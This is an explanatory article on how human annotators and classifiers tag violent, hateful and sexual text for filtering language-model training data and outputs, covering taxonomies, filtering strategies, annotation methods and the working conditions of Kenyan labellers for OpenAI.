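# Human-labelled content filtering for language models: how violent, hateful and sexual text is tagged, and what the method can and cannot remove

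## What human-labelled filtering is and where it acts in training

Human-labelled content filtering is a way of keeping violent, hateful and sexual text out of a language model's training data or its output. People read a sample of passages and label those that belong to each category. A classifier, a smaller model that scores any passage for each category, learns from these labels. The developer then runs the classifier over far more text than people could read, and removes or blocks whatever scores too high. Researchers call the people who label the passages *annotators*, and the list of categories and severity levels they choose from a *taxonomy*. Websites first used such classifiers on readers' comments, and language model developers have used them on training text since at least 2020.

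### How a model picks up such language

A language model learns language from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that did come next. It repeats this step an enormous number of times and treats hateful text the same way as any other text. If slurs often follow a certain kind of opening in the corpus, the model becomes likely to continue similar openings with slurs. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse.

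In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how much the training text affects a model's output. They trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a standard web corpus, and on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents with high toxicity scores ("toxicity" is an umbrella term for rude and abusive language, defined below). Each model wrote 25 short continuations at a time, and the researchers counted how often at least one of the 25 scored as toxic. Without a prompt, this happened 16% of the time for the model trained on all of C4 and 4% of the time for the model trained on the most strictly filtered version. After toxic prompts, the figures were 87% and 41%. Filtering the training text therefore reduced toxic output, but the strictest filter removed 78% of the corpus, and the model trained on what remained still responded to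 toxic prompts with toxic text fairly often.

### Why nobody reads the corpus

Checking every document in C4 by hand, instead of using a classifier, would take a team of 36 people about 200 years. The corpus has about 366 million documents, based on Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter, which left 311 million, or 85%. The estimate assumes that each person reads 200 passages a day, which is roughly the size and pace of a team in Kenya that labelled violent, hateful and sexual text for OpenAI. The team would get through 7,200 documents a day and need about 50,800 working days, at 250 working days a year. This counts each document as one passage, and many web pages are longer than that.

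C4 is also small by current standards. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per document, that is 10 billion documents, which the same team would need more than 5,000 years to read.

People therefore label a sample, and a classifier trained on it labels the rest. By 2025, a language model could instead sort text according to a written policy, without any labelled examples. OpenAI released one such model, but noted in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better.

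### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each passage a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a passage is flagged. If 100 of 10,000 passages are violent, the base rate, the share of all passages that belong to the category, is 1%. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter might flag 150 passages, 80 of them violent. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that are violent, is then 80 out of 150, or 53%. Its recall, the share of violent passages that it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.9, the filter might flag only 50 passages, 45 of them violent, which raises precision to 90% but lowers recall to 45%. Changing the threshold reduces either wrong flags or missed passages while increasing the other, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both.

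A filter's precision falls when violent text is rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. At the threshold of 0.5, the filter caught 80% of the violent passages and wrongly flagged 70 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 0.7%, so its precision was 53%. If only 10 of 10,000 passages were violent, the same filter would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 71 harmless ones, and its precision would be about 10%. A filter that did well on a sample with more violent text can therefore remove mostly harmless text from a real corpus.

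Real corpora are closer to the second case. Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of C4's documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, compared with 4.3% in the corpus behind GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. C4's 0.6% is still about 2.2 million documents.

### Toxicity and the Perspective API

Many of the published figures on this subject, including those from Welbl and colleagues, are scores from one service, the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free tool that scores comments for toxicity. Human raters labelled its training data. As *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains, each comment's label was the share of raters who called it toxic, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic was labelled 0.6.

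Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that although this definition requires both conditions, the annotation scheme let raters label a comment toxic if it met either one.

Under both versions, toxicity is a poor match for violent, hateful and sexual text. A sex scene in a novel or a graphic account of a massacre need not be rude to anyone. A polite argument for expelling a minority is hateful but may pass as civil, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective systematically misses this kind of implicit hate speech. Perspective also returns scores for severe toxicity, threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity, but researchers often keep only the general toxicity score, even when they are studying hate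 speech.

Researchers disagree about what a score means. Welbl and colleagues treat it as a calibrated probability, so text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than text scoring 0.5, but not necessarily more abusive. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If they are right, the base rate matters here too. On an even split, a score of 0.7 means that such passages are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as common among toxic text as among the rest. Where only 1% of text is toxic, the odds are 2.3 to 99, so a passage with that score has about a 2% chance of being toxic.

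Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective to filter training data and 61 in which they used it to evaluate language models. When researchers use it for both, the evaluation repeats the filter's errors and so cannot reveal them. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing new versions. After one such change, 49% fewer prompts in a standard test set counted as toxic when rescored, so toxicity figures from different years are hard to compare.

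Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for its Perspective API, after which nobody will be able to rerun the scoring. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. Jigsaw never documented who the raters were or how they worked, so that information could not be saved.

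### Where the labels can act

A developer can use human labels before, during or after the training that turns a base model into a product.

The earliest place to filter is the pretraining corpus. The developer scores each document and removes those above the threshold before training. The effect is built into the model, so it persists when somebody downloads the model and runs it on their own computer. The filter's mistakes persist too. If it drops harmless text by or about a group of people, the model has less text from which to learn about that group.

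After pretraining, a base model goes through post-training, which makes it follow instructions and refuse some requests but leaves the pretraining text unchanged. The labels at this stage apply to requests and answers instead of web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), human trainers wrote example answers for GPT-4 and ranked the model's own attempts from best to worst. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as a reward signal. It also had classifiers and human reviewers sort users' prompts into content categories, and rewarded the model for refusing prompts in the harmful categories and for answering prompts known to be safe.

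The last stage where filtering can act is after deployment, when an output filter uses a classifier to check what people ask the model or what it writes, without changing the training data. Welbl and colleagues built a simple output filter using a separate classifier trained on human-labelled comments. Their model generated up to four continuations, and the system returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. After toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 fell from 87% to 31%. With the strictest training filter alone it was 41%, and with both filters it was 8%.

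This comparison somewhat overstates the output filter's effectiveness. Perspective scored the text, and the filter's classifier was trained on the same sort of online comments, so the two probably make some of the same mistakes. An output filter also works only while it is switched on, and people who run a downloaded model can leave it out.

The same kind of classifier can be used in all of these places. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety in AI, recommends a larger and slower classifier for training data, where no user is waiting for an answer. It also warns that a classifier that cannot recognise some kind of content in a live product will not recognise it in the training data either.

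### How developers have filtered their corpora

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how developers handled harmful text before pretraining, and sorted their findings into eight strategies. The last column below adds whether each strategy depends on people having labelled passages as harmful.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Example | Human labels of harm |
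|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative source | Trains only on collections that researchers already trust | BERT (Wikipedia and a corpus of books) | No |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a rule of thumb | OpenWebText (pages behind Reddit links with at least three upvotes) | No |
| Quality-based | Keeps pages that resemble trusted text | GPT-3 | No |
| Toxicity classifier | Drops text that a classifier scores as harmful | Dolma, Qwen, Gemma | Yes |
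| Rule-based | Drops text that contains listed words | C4 | No, only a word list |
| URL blacklist | Drops listed websites | Falcon | No, only a site list |
| Human-in-the-loop | Involves people in building the dataset | BLOOM (a list of approved sites), LaMDA (questions and answers with harm labels) | In LaMDA's case |
| Safety policy | Applies the company's own rules | Gemini | Undisclosed |

Only a minority of the model families in the survey therefore use human-labelled filtering in the full sense. The survey lists four under toxicity classifiers, including OLMo. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that OLMo's corpus, Dolma, was run through small classifiers for "hate" and "NSFW" (not safe for work) text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) similarly reports that most pretraining relies on simple filters for particular web addresses or explicit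 profanity, and that these filters remove little.

The cheaper strategies are not good substitutes. Website blacklists can reduce pornography, as *Toxicity of the Commons* notes, but they do not directly address abuse on ordinary sites. Quality filters remove little of the harmful text. When Stranisci and Hardmeier tried one that favours Wikipedia-like text, it removed 15% of sentences but left more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

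The choice of classifier also matters a good deal, so two corpora described as having had toxic text removed can be quite different. In the same experiment, Perspective flagged 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, while the classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments flagged 2,649. A third tool, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of those 2,649.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe a decline in openness. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text. A second group published their filters and sometimes the data; C4 is available both filtered and unfiltered. Most recent developers release neither the filtering code nor its results, and describe their filtering in only a sentence or two. The survey's table lists ten entries as "not mentioned", including Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3.

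The survey is wrong about GPT-4, one of those ten. The system card that OpenAI published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a narrow pretraining filter, which used OpenAI's own classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents likely to contain "inappropriate erotic content". The card describes no equivalent filter for violent or hateful text. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the corpus of that name, had already listed the GPT-4 filter in its review of other developers' practice. GPT-4 belongs under both toxicity classifiers and rule-based filters. The survey may also have missed filters for some of the other nine models, so it is better evidence that developers disclose little than that they don't filter.

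### What developers disclose now

OpenAI went further a year later. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that OpenAI used its Moderation API, a content classifier it also offers to outside developers, and other safety classifiers to filter material including hateful content and violence out of the training data. It also says that most of OpenAI's effective safety work came after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

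The 2026 documents are vaguer. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists hate speech and sexually explicit content as things Google's models should not produce. For the training data, it mentions "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny" and names only personal and other sensitive information as the target of a filter. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions data cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", but does not list the categories.

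The summaries of training data that companies now publish under the EU's AI Act don't fill the gap, because the form covers the removal of illegal content. Most violent or sexual writing is legal, and so is a fair amount of hateful writing. OpenAI says its measures "may include" automated filters, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a one-sentence answer about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

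Filtering is not much better documented for open models. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, released Beam in November 2026 with a technical report of well over a hundred pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the pretraining filter in one paragraph, which says that automated filtering removed NSFW content from the corpus and that detection tailored to individual harms is planned. That paragraph does not mention violence or hate. The report describes post-training in far more detail, including the share of safety examples in one training set (1.6%) and the ratio of harmless to harmful tasks in another (1:5). It also discloses that some of those tasks came from outside vendors with human-curated data. It does not identify the classifier used for the NSFW filter or the source of its labels.

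The other 2026 statements on filtering also do not disclose whether people made the judgements the classifiers learned from, or who those people were. OpenAI disclosed more in 2023. A footnote in the GPT-4 system card describes its practices for annotators who handle sensitive material, including a right to opt out of tasks, mandated breaks, and blurred or greyscale images. It does not give the number of annotators, where they lived or what they earned.

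## Writing the categories and the labelling instructions

Annotators work from a list of categories and written instructions for applying them. The people who write these documents decide what the filter will treat as violent, hateful or sexual, because a classifier learns only the distinctions that annotators have marked. For example, the "sexual" category could include or exclude a clinic's page on contraception. If the instructions don't settle this, some annotators will label the page sexual and others won't, and the classifier will learn from conflicting labels.

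### OpenAI's taxonomy

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the taxonomy behind OpenAI's Moderation API. The taxonomy has five categories, three of them with numbered levels. Level 0 is for passages that deal with the subject but that OpenAI does not want to flag.

| Category | Level | What belongs there | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
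| Sexual | S3 | Sexual content involving minors | Yes |
| | S2 | Sexual activities that could be illegal in real life | Yes |
| | S1 | Erotic content that depicts nothing illegal | Yes |
| | S0 | Non-erotic or contextualised content, such as medical or sex-education material | No |
| Hateful | H2 | Threats or calls for violence against a group | Yes |
| | H1 | Derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | Yes |
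| | H0.a | Neutral statements that mention a group identity | No |
| | H0.b | Hate speech in context, such as a quotation that the writer comments on | No |
| Violence | V2 | Extremely graphic violence | Yes |
| | V1 | Threats, or support for violence | Yes |
| | V0 | Neutral depictions of violence in context | No |
| Self-harm | None | Graphic descriptions of self-harm, or support for it | Yes |
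| Harassment | None | Text that people may use to torment or annoy someone in real life, or that makes harassment more likely | Yes |

The numbers measure different things in different categories. The flagged sexual levels depend on legality, and the flagged hateful levels depend on whether the text threatens or urges violence. The violence levels mix two scales, because V2 depends on how graphic a passage is and V1 on whether it threatens anyone or supports violence. A plainly worded death threat is therefore V1, one level below a gory scene in a horror story, although most people would worry more about the threat. A graphic but neutral account of a battle fits V2 for its detail and V0 for its context, and the published definitions include no rule for choosing between the two.

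Hate and harassment differ mainly in their targets, since hateful content attacks people for belonging to a protected group. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers a newer version of the classifier, lists eight protected characteristics: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Hateful text about an unprotected group, such as chess players, OpenAI's example, counts as harassment.

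The 2022 classifier's output was less detailed than the annotators' labels. It had one score for each of the five categories and one each for S3, H2 and V2. S1 and S2 both counted only as sexual, and no score distinguished V0 passages from text unrelated to violence.

### Why the taxonomy has levels

Levels separate texts that could have very different consequences. Markov and colleagues contrast a call to kill all members of a group with a claim that its members are dishonest. A yes-or-no label for hate would mark both the same way, and a developer who wanted to remove only the first would have to relabel the texts.

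Markov and colleagues also report that levels can greatly reduce disagreement between annotators. They give no figure, but the reasoning is plausible. With a yes-or-no label, an annotator has to judge both what a passage contains and whether it is bad enough to mark. Two people may agree that a love scene is mildly erotic but disagree over whether to label it "sexual". With levels, both can choose S1, and OpenAI's policy determines what happens to S1 text.

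Adding levels also gives annotators more boundaries to disagree about. One annotator may read "they should be driven out of town" as a call for violence (H2) and another as support for a hateful view (H1). This disagreement doesn't affect a filter that removes both levels, but it matters when training a separate classifier for H2.

Level 0 exists because harmful and harmless texts share much of their vocabulary. One sentence in OpenAI's training data warns that threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail. It is harmless, but most of its words could appear in a real threat. Of the 21 examples in the data that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were undesirable and 4 were safe, and OpenAI's models sometimes classed the phrase alone as hate. Annotators can assign level 0 to acceptable text, including medical, educational, quoted and neutral passages, which gives the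 classifier examples of the same words used harmlessly.

Self-harm and harassment have no level 0 in the published taxonomy. The self-harm definition still excludes some harmless text on the subject, such as a page with a helpline number, because that page is neither graphic nor supportive of self-harm.

OpenAI's public definitions no longer spell out all of these exemptions. The 2026 document still excludes sex education and wellness from "sexual", but defines "violence" as any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for neutral accounts. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, includes an example in which the classifier flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86. The guide also warns that a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy,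 not as automatic decisions.

These are short descriptions for customers, and the annotators' instructions may still contain something like V0. But a developer who removed everything that met the public definition of violence from a training corpus would lose a lot of history and war reporting.

### Separating discussion from promotion

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) use that distinction as the basis of a scheme, developed at Microsoft, for labelling web pages in pretraining corpora. For each type of harm, a page is Safe if it is unrelated to the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm, and Toxic if it promotes it. The scheme covers five types: hate and violence (as a single category), ideological harm such as conspiracy theories, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm.

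Topical pages on hate and violence include neutral accounts of extremism and criticism of violent ideologies. Toxic ones promote racial or ethnic hatred, endorse terrorism or take part in targeted harassment. For self-inflicted harm, clinical guidelines on eating disorders are Topical and pro-anorexia communities are Toxic.

Pages that discuss hate and violence are much more common than pages that promote them. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the scheme to a million pages each from C4, FineWeb (another filtered corpus) and Common Crawl (a large public collection of web pages). The table gives the results for two of the harms.

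| Source | Hate and violence: Topical | Hate and violence: Toxic | Sexual: Topical | Sexual: Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| C4 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 3.5% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

If these labels are roughly right, a filter that removed every C4 page about hate or violence would drop about nine pages of discussion for each page of promotion. Sexual content in Common Crawl has more than four Toxic pages for each Topical one, so filtering by subject alone does much less damage there.

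The definition of Toxic sexual content covers graphic exploitation, the normalisation of non-consensual acts, and commercialised underage content, but not erotica about consenting adults. Yet the example page is an ordinary pornography site, and Mendu and colleagues count explicit pornography as Toxic in their results. An annotator who followed the definition literally could disagree with one who followed the example.

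News reports that relay one party's hateful statements about another, without justifying or promoting them, are the hardest pages to label under this scheme. Mendu and colleagues call them "reporting" pages. They count as Topical under the definitions, but they contain the same words as Toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's weaker results on hate and violence to these pages, and found that they made up most of the harmless pages their own classifier wrongly flagged.

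People can also find such pages hard to label. A news site and an extremist site may print the same speech in full, one to inform its readers and the other to recruit them, and the difference may show only in a headline or in the rest of the site. An annotator who sees only an excerpt from the middle of the speech cannot tell the two pages apart.

### Five passages under both schemes

The passages below are invented. The labels follow from the published definitions and are not the output of either classifier.

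| Passage | OpenAI (2022) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| "I know where you park. Talk to my brother again and I'll break your legs." | V1, and probably harassment | Toxic |
| "Talk to my brother again and I'll break your legs," said Marek. The innkeeper went on drying the glasses. | V1 or V0 | Topical, or possibly Safe |
| The councillor shouted an ethnic slur at the family (the report prints the word) and told them to go home. The party suspended him on Tuesday. | H0.b | Topical |
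| Condoms reduce the risk of pregnancy and of many infections. Check the expiry date before you use one. | S0 | Topical |
| Soldiers entered the town at dawn and killed about 300 people, most of them unarmed. The survivors buried them outside the east gate. | V0 | Topical |

The two schemes agree on four of the five passages. Both flag the real threat and keep the news report, the sex-education page and the history. They differ most clearly on the novel. Markov and colleagues give "I will kill you" as an example of a sentence their taxonomy labels as violence, and acknowledge that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. An annotator who saw only Marek's words would choose V1, while one who also read about the innkeeper could argue for V0. Under the Microsoft scheme, the passage should not be Toxic, because the novelist isn't promoting violence. However, the definitions for hate and violence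 don't mention fiction, and a strict reader might not count a tavern scene as a discussion of violence either.

The schemes also record different information about the passages they keep. OpenAI's 2022 classifier treated a V0 passage as a plain negative, so its scores could not be used to count the histories of massacres in a corpus. Microsoft's classifier has a separate output for Topical text, which a developer can use to check how much discussion of violence a corpus contains and how much remains after filtering.

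Even the easy cases need carefully worded definitions. The detailed definitions in *Towards Safer Pretraining* put clinical sexual health resources under Topical, but the caption to the same table describes Safe as "educational", so an annotator who relied on the caption would label the condom page Safe. OpenAI's 2026 public definition of violence would flag the history of the massacre because it depicts death.

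### Following a rule or giving an opinion

Both schemes ask annotators to apply someone else's rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls such instructions prescriptive. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own opinions, so that the labels record how opinions vary.

To show the difference, they recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK, divided them at random into three groups of 20, and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered according to their personal feelings about each post. The second decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group,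 or its members for belonging to it.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much several annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The raw agreement of 73.9% overstates how consistent the annotators were, because a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

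The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions. Annotators in those two groups also disagreed among themselves about much the same posts, which suggests that people given a brief definition fall back on their own views. The detailed guidelines probably explain most of the second group's higher agreement. However, that group's prompt, unlike the third group's, also told annotators to judge objectively and disregard their own feelings, which may have helped.

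Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose posts that had split an earlier panel of three annotators two to one. Agreement would probably be higher in all three groups on an ordinary sample, with more clear-cut posts. The experiment also measured only consistency, which can be high even when the rule is bad.

Prescriptive instructions make errors easier to find. If two annotators disagree, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can correct either problem. Under descriptive instructions, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone. Written rules, if published, also let outsiders see what the filter is meant to do and object to it. In 2021, 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators became public only because a whistleblower revealed them.

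But long rules require annotators to have training and enough time per passage to look things up, and no rulebook covers every passage. Guidelines also don't remove annotators' biases. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In that research, targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in the labels.

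Descriptive labels are better for finding out who objects to what. In one study, LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. A single rule or a majority vote hides such differences. But a survey of opinion needs a representative sample of people for every passage. One team collected labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples.

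A filter has to keep or remove each document, so it applies one rule to everybody's text. For this reason, *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation, and the same reasoning applies to a pretraining corpus. A developer could instead use descriptive labels and remove, say, whatever a third of readers find hateful. What gets removed would then depend on which readers were chosen rather than on a written rule. Perspective's labels, which are shares of raters, are close to this approach, so its scores depend on who those raters were.

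Descriptive labels are still useful before the rules are final. A developer can ask a varied group for their opinions, find the passages they disagree on, and write explicit rules for those.

Many datasets fall between the two approaches. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. The creators of 23 of these (17%) reported no definition of what the annotators were labelling. A classifier trained on such labels applies neither a stated rule nor a known group's opinion. Wang and colleagues also point out that prescriptive rules don't make a dataset neutral, because the people who write the rules bring their own values.

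### A question the rules did not settle

A gap in the labelling instructions can leave an annotator unsure which category applies. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes an example from internal documents. In early March 2022, an employee of Sama, the company OpenAI had hired for the labelling in Kenya, was reading an explicit story. Its opening made clear that the sex was not consensual, but the character's consent later became ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the passage as sexual violence. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

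The difficulty was partly about consent and partly about how much of the text a label should describe. One possible rule is to label a passage by its most serious part, which would make this one sexual violence. Another is to label it by its overall character, which would require the annotator to weigh the opening against the rest. Either rule fits in a sentence, and annotators given the first would probably have agreed about this story.

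The taxonomy that OpenAI published later that year has no "sexual violence" category. Under it, an annotator would label the story S2 if she went by the opening and perhaps S1 if she went by the later part. A filter that removed all erotic text would drop the story either way. If a developer wanted to keep legal erotica and remove depictions of rape, the unanswered question would determine whether the filter removed this story and others like it.

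Markov and colleagues describe regular sessions at OpenAI in which staff reviewed ambiguous passages and clarified the instructions. If this query ever reached one, the answer may have come too late to help much, because Sama delivered its last batch of labels that same month.

### Rules from one country

Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data came from a "US-centric context" and that they designed the taxonomy to fit it. This is most explicit in S2, where they say in a footnote that "illegal" corresponds most closely to what is illegal in the United States. A love scene between two men is therefore S1, but it would be S2 if "illegal" referred to the law of a country that criminalises gay sex. Only about 5% of the classifier's training samples were in languages other than English.

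Microsoft's scheme has a similar limit. Mendu and colleagues worked only with English pages and did not try to cover what particular cultures find offensive. Their example is a page recommending head massages, which could offend readers in cultures that regard the head as sacred.

Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful. On that evidence, an American definition of V1 or H2 would probably need less adjustment for use abroad than one of S1.

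Rules also change within a country. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have revised their policies on transphobic speech. A classifier trained on labels made before a revision keeps applying the old policy until someone relabels the data and retrains the classifier.

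## The labelling work: who reads the text, at what pace and at what cost to them

Developers often hire outsourcing firms to apply their categories. OpenAI does not name the firms it uses. The best-documented case is the work that Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, did for OpenAI between November 2021 and March 2022. Perrigo reported on it in January 2023, using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

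### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to have people label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama assigned about three dozen workers to three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI sent them tens of thousands of passages, from around 100 words to well over 1,000 words long. Some described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail. The Guardian's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (2023) gives a higher count of 51 people on the OpenAI account, which may include people who reviewed images.

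Most of the workers were "agents", junior labellers who read each passage and chose a label. Senior labellers, called quality analysts, checked the agents' work. Richard Mathenge, who led the team on sexual content, told Alex Kantrowitz of TheWrap that the labels included child sexual abuse material, illegal, erotic and non-sexual. These labels closely resemble levels S3 to S0 in the taxonomy that OpenAI published later in 2022.

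OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the workers contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove toxic text from the training data of tools like ChatGPT. The labels therefore helped filter both outputs and training data, though OpenAI did not say how many were used for each. Kantrowitz describes the work as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is post-training on people's rankings of a model's answers. That is probably a mistake, because the workers describe sorting passages into categories.

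### Pace, pay and counselling

The workers, Sama and OpenAI gave Perrigo different accounts of the working conditions.

| | Workers and their documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | OpenAI set no productivity targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 for agents, up to $2 for quality analysts | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama was responsible for pay |
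| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers could choose only group sessions, and managers repeatedly refused another's requests for individual ones | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | OpenAI understood that Sama offered wellness programmes and individual counselling |

The two figures for pace, 250 and 70 passages in nine hours, give an agent just over two minutes and nearly eight minutes per passage respectively. If the passages averaged 500 words and the agent read 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, reading 250 would take 8.7 hours, leaving almost no time to choose labels or take a break. Reading 70 would take about two and a half hours.

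OpenAI's spending allows a rough check of the two disputed paces. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work and said the total came to only about $150,000 because the contracts ended early. That would buy 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. In that time the teams would have produced about 93,000 labels at Sama's pace, or between 200,000 and 330,000 at the workers' pace. Sama's figure fits better with "tens of thousands" of passages, but the calculation can't settle the dispute because the workers' figure also fits if several people labelled each passage.

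Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, recalled a much faster pace, viewing up to 700 passages a day, according to an extract from the Guardian's article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That allows 46 seconds per passage. Checking a label can take less time than choosing one, which may explain part of the difference.

The evidence on pay is better, because Perrigo saw payslips. Agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a monthly bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material. They could also earn commission for speed and accuracy. An agent who exceeded every target took home $1.44 an hour, less than both the lowest rate in Sama's range and the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74, but said that OpenAI's $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits,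 quality analysts and team leaders. Mathenge remembers earning less than Perrigo's figures, about $1 an hour.

Sama and the workers may both be partly right about counselling. The four workers agreed that they were entitled to sessions but said that these were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Mathenge told TheWrap that the counsellor who came was unqualified and asked questions such as "What is your name?" ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* reports that four former workers told Kenya's parliament in a July 2023 petition that they had received no psychosocial support at all. OpenAI did not respond to that claim, but acknowledged that the work was challenging and said that it sets wellness standards for its annotators.

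OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. But when the project closed, workers whom Sama moved to other projects lost the $70 bonus, which was 29% of their basic pay and bonus combined. Anyone who had asked to leave the project earlier would probably have lost it too.

### The early end of the contracts

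In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. Some were classed as child sexual abuse in a billing document that Perrigo saw. Sama said it ended the pilot and cancelled the text contracts because OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

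Four employees said managers gave them another reason for ending the OpenAI work, which was a TIME investigation, published on February 14, into Sama's treatment of Facebook content moderators in Nairobi. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the company would wind down the work. The timing fits either explanation, and both may have played a part.

The text contracts ended eight months early, and some workers lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when Sama's human resources staff said the company no longer wanted to expose employees to such content, the team replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

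In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and language work by March and concentrate on labelling images and video.

### What the work does to annotators

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the reading had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse. Okinyi told TheWrap that he had experienced insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife left him because of how he had changed. Mathenge saw his team become withdrawn and reluctant to come to work, though he said they were proud of what they had done. These accounts are evidence that text alone can cause lasting distress, but they come from a handful of people who chose to speak, so they can't show how common that distress is.

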